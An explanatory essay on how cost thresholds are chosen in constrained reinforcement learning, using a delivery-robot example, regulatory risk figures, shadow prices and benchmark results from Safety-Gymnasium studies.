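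This is a sensible way to test an algorithm. The limit is below the cost an unconstrained agent would incur, so it should change the agent's behaviour, and the same rule works for tasks whose costs are in different units. Testing three fractions also gives more information than testing one. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed limit of 50 for their other set of tasks, in which robots run around a circle without leaving a safe strip, so thresholds can have different origins even within one paper.

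Half of the unconstrained cost is much harder to defend as a safety requirement. Each threshold is just half the cost that one algorithm reached in a million training steps, although figures like 151.99 for a simulated cheetah and 20.14 for a humanoid look precise. With longer training, the unconstrained agent would probably learn to run faster, which would raise the speed limit. The cheetah's limit is more than seven times the humanoid's because the unconstrained cheetah accumulated more speed, not because it would do less harm in a collision.

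The delivery robot has the same problem. Without a rule, it takes the shortcut and makes 5 crossings on each trip, so the three fractions give thresholds of 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 crossings per trip. Even the strictest threshold lets the robot enter the pedestrian zone on every trip, because the footpath has only one crossing.

Suppose a new route opens with a return of 11 and 20 crossings. An unconstrained robot would take it, and this worse behavior would raise the 50% threshold from 2.5 to 10. The pedestrians would be no more willing than before to have a robot among them, and a crossing would be no less dangerous.

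### Whatever the agent can learn

A designer can also start with a strict limit and loosen it until the agent learns something useful. Results from Ray and colleagues show why a designer might do this. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot called Doggo, one of their λ-adjusting algorithms roughly met the limit but earned essentially no return. Another kept about 5% of an unconstrained agent's return. The same robot learned to walk well without a limit. Ray and colleagues kept the limit at 25 and concluded that the field needed better algorithms.

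Someone who has to deliver a working robot may have to loosen the limit if the agent can't learn under it. Loosening the limit is also a reasonable way to diagnose the problem, because if the agent learns at a limit of 100 but not at 25, the constraint is at least part of the difficulty. But the resulting threshold depends on the algorithm as much as on the task. Suppose a delivery robot never tries a detour that avoids all crossings during training. Every threshold below one crossing per trip will then seem impossible, and the operator may conclude that the service can't run without one, even though a more thorough search would have found the detour.

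A second problem is that the operator sees the return while adjusting the limit. An operator who keeps loosening the limit until the return looks good enough has chosen a return and accepted whatever cost came with it. OpenAI's blog post describes the opposite order, where the designer decides on the outcome first and then finds out how that choice affects performance.

### What experts know about the task

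Knowledge of the task should be a better guide, but benchmark designers mostly use it to define the cost function, not to set the threshold. For example, in one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball. One forefinger joint can normally turn 20 degrees in either direction, but in the safety version, each step on which it turns more than 10 degrees has a cost of 1. In the circle tasks that Zhang and colleagues use, the circle has a radius of 10, and there is a cost when the robot is more than 3 units to the left or right of the centre, or more than 2.5 units for a humanoid.

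In each case the designer has to choose both the limit that defines a violation, such as 10 degrees, and the amount of violation to permit, such as 25 steps per episode. An engineer who knew how the joint wears could defend the 10-degree limit. To defend the 25-step threshold, the engineer would also need to know how wear builds up, since spending 25 steps per episode outside the safe range might be harmless or might ruin the finger within a week.

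Even then, experts can settle only part of the question. They can establish that one threshold wears out the finger in a month and another in a year, but whether a month is acceptable depends on who pays for new fingers. If the operator pays, the operator can decide. But in the dosing example from Dragazis and Pacchiano, a patient bears the toxicity. A doctor can say what level of toxicity is dangerous, but choosing the share of patients who may exceed it is a judgement about how much harm to accept. The delivery robot raises the same problem, since the people in the pedestrian zone bear the risk and the operator collects the return.

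### Borrowing a limit from a regulator

Some other fields have published figures for how much risk people may impose on each other. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, suggests that workers should ordinarily face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk, the figure is 1 in 10,000. The HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable.

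These figures came out of a public process. After a long inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that the HSE publish guidance on tolerable risk. The HSE published its first version in 1988, invited comments, and revised it in 1992. The 2001 document extended the approach to other industries and presented the figures as guidelines rather than rigid limits.

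To turn an annual risk of death into a threshold for the delivery robot, the operator needs two more numbers. Let N be the number of trips per year, and let q be the chance that a single crossing kills the person most exposed to the robot, perhaps someone who runs a market stall in the pedestrian zone. When these chances are small, that person's annual risk is about N × d × q, where d is the expected number of crossings per trip. If the risk may be at most R, then

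d ≤ R / (N × q).

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips a year and q is 1 in 100 million. The HSE's upper figure for the public, 1 in 10,000, gives a threshold of 1. The robot could then take the footpath on every trip, with a return of 8. The broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million gives a threshold of 0.01, so the robot would have to take the detour on 99 trips out of 100, with a return of 4.04.

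An expected-cost limit suits this calculation quite well, because the annual risk is a sum of small probabilities. The inputs are harder to get right. If q is ten times higher than assumed, the threshold has to be ten times lower, and the operator can't learn q from a simulation that only counts crossings. If the operator buys nine more robots for the same town, N goes up tenfold and each robot's threshold has to fall to a tenth of what it was. The operator would also need a separate limit for each group of people who face the risk, because the average can stay within the limit even when crossings are concentrated in one neighbourhood.

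The HSE's approach also differs from a constrained problem in how it treats risks below the upper limit. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the HSE expects the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A constrained agent will use every crossing the threshold allows if more crossings bring a higher return. An operator who sets d at the HSE's upper limit therefore leaves out the duty to keep reducing risk below it. The lower figure, 1 in a million, fits a threshold better and is closer to the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe.

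#### One in a billion

Aviation regulators use a far smaller number. To certify a large passenger aircraft, a manufacturer must show that each possible catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one occurrence per billion flight hours. According to the European certification guidance, this figure is based on a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about 10% of these were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. They acknowledge that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

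Like Zhang and colleagues, the aviation regulators based a limit on measurements of existing behaviour. But the regulators measured how often serious accidents happened in real flights, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how fast a simulated robot ran without constraints. The accident rate still matters to passengers if the technology changes. If designs improve, regulators who repeat the exercise will arrive at a stricter limit, but a limit based on an unconstrained agent usually becomes looser as the agent gets better at its task.

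The aviation figure also shows the risk of copying a standard directly. If a simulated episode has 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, it covers 100 seconds of flight. One catastrophe per billion hours then gives a threshold of about 0.00000000003 catastrophes per episode. No agent could learn to meet this by trial and error, because it would almost certainly never experience a catastrophe. Testing wouldn't help much either, since establishing the rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe.

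Aircraft manufacturers get around this by combining the measured failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of how the parts back each other up. A designer using constrained reinforcement learning would need a comparable argument. The cost could count something more frequent, such as flying too close to another aircraft, but the regulator's number would then be only as useful as the designer's evidence of how often a close pass leads to a collision.

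### Whether anyone asks the people affected

In all the benchmark experiments above, the researchers chose the threshold themselves. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully cover constraints based on human concerns, which they consider essential when people work alongside AI systems. In 2019 OpenAI suggested that governments might eventually use such measurements to create safety standards. A standard for the delivery robot would at least take the choice of threshold away from whoever profits from the crossings.

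The operator could also ask the people who use the pedestrian zone, but few of them could say whether they would accept a threshold of 1 or only 0.01, so the operator would have to put the question in terms they can judge. At 10,000 trips a year, a threshold of 1 allows about 27 crossings a day, and 0.01 allows about two a week. People who walk there every day can form a view about those rates, especially if the operator also tells them how likely a crossing is to injure someone.

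## The price a threshold implies

An operator who limits the delivery robot to 0.5 crossings per trip implicitly sets a price on crossings, because the robot has to give up some return for each one it avoids. Economists call this a shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce that has no market price. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (Gao, 2019) credits the economist Jan Tinbergen with proposing the idea in the 1930s and Leonid Kantorovich with later showing that the shadow price equals the Lagrange multiplier at the best solution. Here the scarce thing is permitted cost, and the shadow price is the return gained per extra unit of it.

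### Why the multiplier is a slope

The return–cost curve V(d) is concave because the agent can mix policies. So at any threshold where strict feasibility holds, a straight line can touch the curve there and lie on or above it everywhere else. The multiplier λ* is the slope of such a line.

To see why, fix a threshold d and let λ* be the multiplier that makes the best Lagrangian score as small as possible. With no duality gap, that score equals V(d). No policy can beat the best score, so for every policy π,

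V(d) ≥ J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d).

Now take another threshold, d′, and let π be the best policy there. Its return is V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that meets the curve at d, and the inequality means the curve never rises above this line. If the curve has a single slope at d, only one such line exists, and λ* equals the curve's slope there.

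The first inequality also applies to the best policy at d. This policy has a return of V(d) and a cost of at most d, so the right-hand side is at least V(d). By the inequality, it is also at most V(d), so the two sides are equal, and the policy has the highest possible Lagrangian score. Since λ*d is the same for every policy, this policy also maximizes reward minus λ* times cost. The equality forces λ*(J_c(π) − d) to be zero, so either the price is zero or the policy uses its whole allowance. The standard name for this condition is complementary slackness (Bariya, *Duality in Optimization*, 2026).

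The converse doesn't hold, since at λ = 4 the footpath tied for the best score but broke the threshold of 0.5. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why such ties should be common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a constrained problem often needs a randomized one, and then both kinds must tie for the best score at λ*. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), when there is only one constraint, the two deterministic policies in the coin toss are each optimal at a different multiplier. The operator can therefore avoid the tie by finding them separately, and then only has to work out the odds.

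### The robot's prices

For the delivery robot, the prices are the slopes of the curve:

| Threshold d | Best return | Implied price per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 4 + 4d | 4 |
| Exactly 1 | 8 | Anything from 0.5 to 4 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 7.5 + 0.5d | 0.5 |
| Exactly 5 | 10 | Anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Above 5 | 10 | 0 |

At d = 1 the curve bends, and every line with a slope from 0.5 to 4 touches it there without cutting through it. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses the general rule that any slope between those on the two sides of a bend can serve as the multiplier. The operator would gain return at a rate of 0.5 per crossing by loosening the limit and lose it at a rate of 4 by tightening it, so this threshold does not imply a single price for a crossing.

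Gao shows that at a bend a multiplier is only an upper bound on the gain from relaxing the constraint, and suggests using the smallest multiplier. The robot's smallest multiplier is 0.5, which is exactly right for an operator who wants to loosen the limit but too low by a factor of eight for one who wants to tighten it.

An algorithm that adjusts λ doesn't necessarily stop at the smallest value. Suppose it uses d = 1 and starts from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.2. The robot takes the shortcut once, at a cost of 5, and λ rises to 0.8. The footpath is now best and its cost is exactly 1, so λ stays at 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, λ stops at 2. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting value of 4.5, it falls to 3.9 and stops there. All three runs end on the footpath, but reading the final λ as the price of a crossing gives a different price for each run.

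#### How far the price can be trusted

Even where the price is unique, it is accurate only for small changes in the threshold, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls it a first-order prediction. At d = 0.5 the robot's price is 4, which implies that raising the threshold to 1.5 would add 4 to the return. The actual gain is 2.25, because the return curve flattens as the threshold rises.

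The inequality for d′ shows that loosening a threshold never raises the return by more than the price predicts, and tightening it never lowers the return by less. At d = 2 the price is 0.5, which suggests that banning crossings altogether would reduce the return by 1, but the actual reduction is 4.5. An operator who relies on the current price will therefore tend to underestimate how much a much stricter rule would reduce the return.

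*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that a high multiplier at the optimum means the agent is sacrificing a lot of reward to reduce cost, which is true of the last unit of cost reduction but not necessarily of the total. At d = 0.9 the robot earns 2.4 less than it would without the rule, and at d = 1.1 it earns 1.95 less. These sacrifices are similar, but the multiplier is 4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

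Sometimes the price stays accurate even for a large change in the threshold. In the carbon-limited factory that Rawat simulates, λ* is 1.20 at a threshold of 31.35, which is 30% of what the best unconstrained policy emits. Removing the limit would raise emissions by about 73 tons, so the predicted gain is about 88, close to the exact gain of 86.6. The prediction is close because the factory meets its limit mostly by switching energy source. Clean energy costs 3 more per unit of output and emits 2.5 tons less, which is exactly 1.20 per ton avoided.

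### If the robot must always take the same route

All of this depends on mixing routes. If the operator insists on one fixed route, the curve becomes a step function. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 gains nothing, while raising it to 1 gains 4, so the slope no longer measures what an extra crossing is worth. The Lagrangian calculation still gives 6 at d = 0.5, the return from the coin toss, but the best fixed route earns only 4, leaving a duality gap of 2.

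If the robot must keep to a single route, there may also be no penalty coefficient that makes it choose the best route within the threshold. Suppose a fourth route, along a canal, has a return of 8.5 and 3 crossings, which makes it the best single route at d = 3. With a penalty coefficient w it scores 8.5 − 3w. This beats the footpath only if w is below 0.25 and the shortcut only if w is above 0.75, so no coefficient makes the canal the top choice. A robot that can mix routes does better without the canal, because an equal mix of footpath and shortcut also has 3 crossings on average and has a return of 9.

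The same thing can happen when a designer trains a neural network. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives the example of minimising a loss of cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x at most ε. With ε = 0.6, the right answer has a loss of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.75. A designer who knew this multiplier might minimise cos x + 0.75 sin x instead. That sum is lowest at x = π/2, where it equals 0.75 but sin x is 1, which breaks the limit. At the right answer the sum is 1.25, its highest value in the range.

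Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem if the network can represent random policies well. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, measured by the total difference in action probabilities, the resulting occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They also show that the duality gap shrinks as ε does. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the difference in occupation measures is 100ε, so the network has to be quite accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

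### What else changes the price

Suppose the operator doubles every reward, so that the three original routes earn 8, 16 and 20. The curve's height and slopes double, so the prices become 8 and 1. The best policy at each threshold stays the same, because doubling every return doesn't change their order. With a fixed penalty, however, the best policy can change. At w = 0.9, the robot took the footpath before the doubling, but now it takes the shortcut and makes five crossings instead of one.

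Adding a flat bonus of 3 to every trip doesn't change the prices, because it raises the whole curve without changing its slope. Changing the units of cost rescales the prices. If the operator logs each crossing as 10 units of cost, the price of 4 per crossing becomes 0.4 per unit.

The operator can therefore get useful information from a price of "4 per crossing" if the returns are in pounds, but very little if they are points that a programmer made up to help the robot learn.

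The price also depends on which other routes are available. If roadworks close the footpath, the best the robot can do is mix the detour and the shortcut. The curve then runs straight from 4 to 10, and the price at d = 0.5 drops from 4 to 1.2, even though the robot's return also drops, from 6 to 4.6. If the footpath stays open but the town improves the detour so that it earns 7, the price at d = 0.5 falls to 1. In both cases the rule and the danger to pedestrians are unchanged. So a high price can result from a strict rule or a poor detour.

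This is why the same threshold usually implies different prices in two tasks. Paternain and colleagues note that the relationship between thresholds and penalty coefficients "is not trivial". Finding the coefficient that matches a given threshold requires the slope of the curve, which the operator usually doesn't know before training.

### Equal thresholds or equal prices

An operator with several robots has to decide whether to give them all the same threshold or the same price per crossing. Suppose a second robot works in another part of town and earns 5 with no crossings or 5.5 with two. It can mix these options, so each permitted crossing adds 0.25 to its earnings, up to two crossings. The operator will accept a total of 2 expected crossings when each robot makes one trip.

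| How the operator divides the allowance | First robot's return | Second robot's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing each | 8 | 5.25 | 13.25 |
| Both crossings to the first robot | 8.5 | 5 | 13.5 |

Equal thresholds waste some return here because the second crossing is worth 0.5 to the first robot and only 0.25 to the second. The operator can raise the total return by moving allowance from one robot to another whenever the recipient would gain more from a little extra than the other would lose by giving it up. The total is highest when no such move is left, which means that a single price, 0.5 in this example, fits both robots.

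The operator still needs the limit of 2, because the price alone doesn't determine how the robots behave. At 0.5 per crossing, the footpath and the shortcut tie for the first robot, so it could make anywhere from one crossing to five. At 0.6 the two robots make one crossing in total, and at 0.4 they make five.

Equal prices, unlike equal thresholds, also require the operator to compare the two robots' returns. Suppose the second robot's programmer multiplies its rewards by ten, so that it earns 50 or 55. Each crossing now adds 2.5 to its return, more than the 0.5 that the first robot gets from its second crossing. The best division becomes one crossing each, although only the scoring of deliveries has changed.

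Equal prices also treat the two neighbourhoods the same. The efficient division sends every crossing through the first neighbourhood, which doubles the number there and adds 0.25 to the return. People who live there may reasonably object. Equal prices are easier to defend when all the costs fall on the same person, or when the cost is something the operator pays for, such as computing time.

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this second kind that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Its costs are edits to the part of the graph it is using, steps taken, and text passed to a language model. For each question, a user can set either a hard cap or a price on these resources without retraining the system. The two controls can behave quite differently over a batch of questions, although the paper calls the prices "equivalent"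 to budgets. A cap gives every question the same maximum, including easy questions that don't need it. With a price, the system can use more resources on questions where the extra work helps, but the user doesn't know the total in advance.

### Why designers usually state the threshold

An early experiment shows how hard it can be to get the right behaviour by choosing a fixed penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm of that name and compared it with fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a circle task for a simulated four-legged robot. The penalty coefficients were 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The new algorithm, which was given a limit on cost instead of a penalty coefficient, found a compromise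 between reward and cost.

The jump between 1 and 5 resembles the delivery robot's switch from the footpath to the detour at w = 4, but the experiment can't show that the cause is the same. Achiam and colleagues tried no coefficient between 1 and 5, so 2 or 3 might have worked. Their robot may also have failed at 5 because the penalty discouraged it from moving before it had learned to run, in which case the problem was with learning, not with the best policy for that coefficient.

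The same experiments show that the right λ can change during training. Achiam and colleagues also tested an algorithm that adjusts λ gradually. On Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until about iteration 350. Before then, the robot couldn't run and had little to gain from leaving the safe region, so a low λ was enough to keep it inside. When it learned to run, the cost spiked because λ couldn't rise fast enough. Starting with a very high λ isn't a good solution either, because in simpler tasks a starting value of 1,000 kept the agent within its limit but could substantially reduce its return.

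In a more recent study outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez and colleagues tried to make a neural network use half of its possible connections by penalising the number it used. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty coefficient that came within one percentage point of the target. An earlier study had reached the same target in a single run with a constrained method.

Another argument for thresholds over penalty coefficients is that they are more honest about what the robot is permitted to do. If the operator raises the delivery robot's threshold from 0.5 to 1, anyone who reads the specification can see that the robot is now allowed to make twice as many crossings. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 4.1 to 3.9 looks like routine tuning, even though it takes the robot from no crossings to one on every trip.

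Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference. It is also the natural choice when the designer knows the price and has no limit in mind. If the only consequence of a crossing were a fine of 3, in the same units as the return, the operator could set w = 3. The robot would take the footpath, and the operator would not need to choose a threshold.

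## How much learned behaviour depends on the threshold

An operator will rarely be sure exactly what threshold to set. For the delivery robot, the HSE's stricter level of risk gave a threshold of 0.01 crossings per trip, but that calculation depended on a guess about how often a crossing kills someone. If the true chance is ten times lower, the threshold could be 0.1. The robot's return would then rise only from 4.04 to 4.4, but people in the pedestrian zone would face 1,000 crossings a year instead of 100.

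In theory, when a threshold is binding, the best policy's expected cost equals the threshold, so it rises and falls with it. The return may change a lot, either because the return–cost curve is steep at that point or because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour. A trained agent may also depart from the theory because training fails to bring its cost to the threshold.

### Steep and flat stretches of the curve

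The implied price measures how sensitive the return is to a small change in the threshold. Without a table of routes, an operator has to train many agents to estimate how the return varies with the threshold.

Spoor and colleagues did this for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot performs navigation tasks (circle, goal, button and push), and in the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant runs under a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed penalty coefficients between 0.1 and 10 and plotted average return against average cost. They also trained agents at two thresholds per task, using three ways of setting the multiplier. They ran each setup with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

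These coefficients don't measure how much reward one unit of cost is worth, because the researchers rescaled the updates so that reward and cost have equal influence at a coefficient of 1, whatever their units. Even with this rescaling, the coefficient they chose to match a cost threshold of 25 ranged from 0.73 in the pushing task to 4.33 in the button task.

The curve of return against cost has a different shape in each task. In the circle task, the return climbs steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. In the button task, the slope is roughly the same throughout. The hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

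The hopper's curve can't be the true return–cost curve, which never bends upwards because an agent can mix policies. So either training settled on inferior policies in the middle of the range, or averaging and smoothing across runs distorted the curve. The measured shape also depends on the algorithm. Spoor and colleagues used the PPO algorithm for their main experiments, but in a preliminary five-seed test on the circle task, SAC produced a different curve and a worse trade-off.

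The agents trained with thresholds show how uneven the effect is. These are the results for the usual update, which adjusts λ gradually:

| Task | Thresholds | Return at the lower threshold | Return at the higher | Cost at the lower threshold | Cost at the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 9.6 | 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 25.5 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 26.7 |
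| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 24.5 | 357.8 |
| Walker | 25 and 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 | 22.6 | 381.7 |
| Cheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 | 22.3 | 315.4 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 | 27.8 | 323.5 |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 25 more than triples the return in the goal task, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. The same increase produces no visible gain in the circle task, where results vary so much between runs that a real change of about 7 in either direction could go unnoticed. A change as large as the one in the goal task would still be visible. When the hopper's threshold rises sixteenfold, its violations rise almost fifteenfold, with no gain in return.

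The circle result is a little surprising because both costs lie in the part of the curve that Spoor and colleagues describe as steep. One of their fixed coefficients gave a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9, so the steep part probably ends well below a cost of 20 and looks wider because of smoothing.

They also conclude that cost limits are generally more restrictive in the running tasks because those curves are steeper, although they attribute the steepness to differences in scale. Returns in the running tasks are in the thousands, so even a small proportional change gives a large slope. Proportionally, the navigation tasks look more sensitive. Raising the threshold from 10 to 25 multiplies the button agent's return by 12, while raising it from 25 to 400 increases the walker's return by 9%.

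### One threshold for every task

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested what happens when different tasks share a threshold. They gave harder navigation tasks higher thresholds in their main experiments, then repeated the experiments with a threshold of 20 for every task. The table shows their results for a standard algorithm that adjusts λ and observes the true costs. It omits the goal task, whose threshold was already 20.

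| Task | Original threshold | Return at that threshold | Return at 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

The running robots gain little from a fourfold increase in the threshold, while the other two tasks lose most of their return. Li, Ruan and Geng call this loss a performance collapse and say it makes the algorithms impossible to tell apart. Their method, which learns the constraint from comparisons between episodes, fell from 8.73 to 1.78 on the button task. They do not report how much results varied between runs with the shared threshold, so it is hard to tell which remaining differences between algorithms are real.

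Return in the button task seems to fall steadily with cost rather than collapse below a critical threshold. The two studies report returns of about 0.5 at a cost of 8, 2.6 at 18.5, 5.6 at 27 and 9.0 at 38. The training setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but these points lie close to a straight line, as Spoor and colleagues also found. The algorithm also met the threshold of 20 in both tasks, with costs of 19.8 and 18.5. The button agent does badly at 20 because it gets very little return at low costs, so halving its threshold removes most of its return.

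Spoor and colleagues respond to this variation by recommending at least two thresholds for each task, usually one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter:

| Task | Recommended thresholds |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, cheetah and ant | 5 and 400 |

The recommended thresholds do not include 25, the usual benchmark value. They are meant for testing algorithms, not for ensuring safety. In the button task, for example, a threshold of 150 lets the robot do something unsafe on 15% of its steps.

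### Jumps between kinds of behaviour

If the delivery robot has to take the same route every time, its curve is a step function. The return rises by 4 at a threshold of 1 and by 2 at a threshold of 5, and nothing changes in between. Testing only a few thresholds can therefore be misleading. An operator who tries 2, 3 and 4 will see identical behaviour and may decide that the exact number is unimportant, even though the return doubles between 0.9 and 1.1. For most thresholds between 1 and 5, the robot also leaves much of its allowance unused. At 4.9 it makes one crossing per trip, so raising the threshold by about 2%, to 5, multiplies the crossings by five.

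Trained agents can show the same kind of jump, but averages tend to hide it. When Spoor and colleagues trained the cheetah with a fixed coefficient chosen for a threshold of 400, its average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across runs. An episode's cost is always between 0 and 1,000, so the largest possible standard deviation with an average of 284 is about 450. The actual standard deviation was close to that maximum, so nearly every run had a cost near 0 or near 1,000.

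Seven runs with a cost of about 10 and three with a cost of about 920 would roughly reproduce the published figures. This split also fits the returns, since seven runs near 2,850 and three near 7,000 would give about the published average of 4,089 and standard deviation of 1,972. The split is a reconstruction from averages, but there is a plausible reason for it. Each step above the speed limit costs 1, however fast the cheetah is running, so once it is over the limit, it can run at full speed without adding to the cost of that step.

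The split also affects which method looks best. The fixed coefficient ranks first for the cheetah at this threshold because it has the highest return and its average cost is below 400. But an operator deploys one agent, not the average of ten, and if the reconstruction is right, there is a 30% chance that the agent will break the speed limit more than 90% of the time. The third method that Spoor and colleagues tested had a lower return of 3,366, but its average cost was 387 with a standard deviation of only 62. Most operators who cared about the limit would presumably prefer it.

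### When the algorithm misses the threshold

That third method is a PID controller, which engineers commonly use to keep a quantity close to a target. The gradual update changes λ by adding up past excesses over the threshold. The controller also responds to the size of the current excess, which can reduce the swings that the gradual update tends to produce.

Across eight tasks, two thresholds and three methods, 18 of the 48 average costs were above the threshold. The fixed coefficients and the PID controller each exceeded it in 7 of 16 cases, and the gradual update exceeded it in 4. Some costs were also far below the threshold. In the circle task, for example, the fixed coefficient chosen for a threshold of 25 produced a cost of 4.75.

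When agents exceed their cost threshold, their returns alone can make the threshold look unimportant. On the goal task, the PID controller had a return of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5 at a threshold of 10, and a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8 at a threshold of 25. The agents exceeded the threshold in both cases and behaved much the same. The gradual update met the threshold of 10, but its return was only 6.6. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of the PID controller, so a better-tuned version might have followed the threshold more closely.

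The choice of threshold also changed which method performed best. A method counted only if its average cost was within the threshold, and the methods that qualified were then compared on return. The gradual update was best in the goal, button and push tasks at a threshold of 10, while the PID controller was best in the circle, button and push tasks at 25. No method qualified in the goal task at 25, although two exceeded the threshold by only about 0.5. The walker was the only task in which the same method was best at both thresholds.

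Some of these changes in ranking may be luck. At a threshold of 25, the PID controller fails on the hopper with an average cost of 26.6. The standard deviation is 15.7, so the average over ten runs is uncertain by about 5 in either direction. Another ten runs could easily have averaged below 25.

#### Leaving a margin

An average cost below the threshold doesn't mean that most runs stay below it. In the button task, the PID controller met the threshold of 25 with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about half of the runs exceed the threshold. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter threshold than the one they want to meet.

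How much return such a margin sacrifices depends on how steeply return changes with the threshold. With the same spread, the average cost in the button task would have to be about 11 to keep 95% of runs below 25. At a threshold of 10, the only method that met the limit had a return of 0.47, compared with 5.41 for the PID controller at 25. In the circle task, where the curve is flat, a similar margin would sacrifice almost no return.

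#### Missing the threshold because the cost is wrong

An algorithm can also meet the threshold on the measured cost but exceed the threshold on the true cost. Li, Ruan and Geng trained agents with a cost function learned from comparisons and safety labels, as in Safe RLHF. In the button task, the average learned cost was −0.51, just within the learned threshold of 0, but the true cost was 50.78, well above the true threshold of 40.

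They attribute the error to rare episodes with very high costs, which the learned function underestimates. Their own method raises the learned costs of unsafe episodes, and it reduced the true cost to 37.51. Tightening the threshold for the original method in the goal task also lowered the true cost, but with a worse trade-off between return and safety than their method. The comparisons in these experiments came from the true costs, not from people, so human judgements could add further errors.

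### Looser thresholds that don't help

In theory, loosening a threshold can't reduce the best achievable return, because every policy that was feasible before is still feasible. But training doesn't always find the best policy. With the gradual update, the ant's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when its threshold rose from 25 to 400. Results at 400 varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance, but they show no sign that allowing more cost helped.

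*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated car to join a busy motorway, with cost thresholds of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The average cost was highly sensitive to the threshold, but the average reward changed only slightly. Both were best at 0.01. Loosening the threshold to 0.1 raised the cost without improving the reward. At 0.001, the agent learned more slowly and the cost didn't fall any further.

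Li, Yuan and colleagues conclude that designers can tune the threshold for safety without affecting the reward. This may hold only for systems like theirs, in which a separate module replaces any action that it predicts will be unsafe. That module could be keeping the reward steady at every threshold, and a car without it might face a sharper trade-off. The result also conflicts with their proposal to set the threshold partly according to how much risk the user is willing to take, because within the range they tested, a user who accepted more risk would get little or nothing in return.

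*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to treat a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had to keep the patient's blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, below a dangerous level. Across cost thresholds from 2.8 to 3.3, the average organ-failure score didn't rise or fall steadily, and the share of test episodes in which lactate stayed safe changed sharply. One version of Constrained Policy Optimization was almost perfectly safe at some thresholds and clearly less safe at others.

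These swings may have little to do with the threshold. Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once, and their five random seeds changed only the test conditions. A policy that does badly at one threshold could be the result of an unlucky training run, and testing the same policy more wouldn't reveal this.

In another, more striking comparison, they set the cost threshold at 2.9, with eight treatment decisions per episode. When the agent could choose the timing of its decisions, Constrained Policy Optimization kept lactate at a safe level in every test episode. When the decisions came at fixed intervals, it did so in only 0.6% of episodes. This comparison is also based on one training run for each version, but it supports their advice to choose the threshold together with the algorithm and the timing of decisions, since a threshold that works with one system may give little protection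 with another.

### How many training runs are enough

Ten runs per threshold are enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the goal task, but small effects require far more. In the circle task, detecting a difference of 2 in return would take about 130 runs per threshold, given how much the published results vary.

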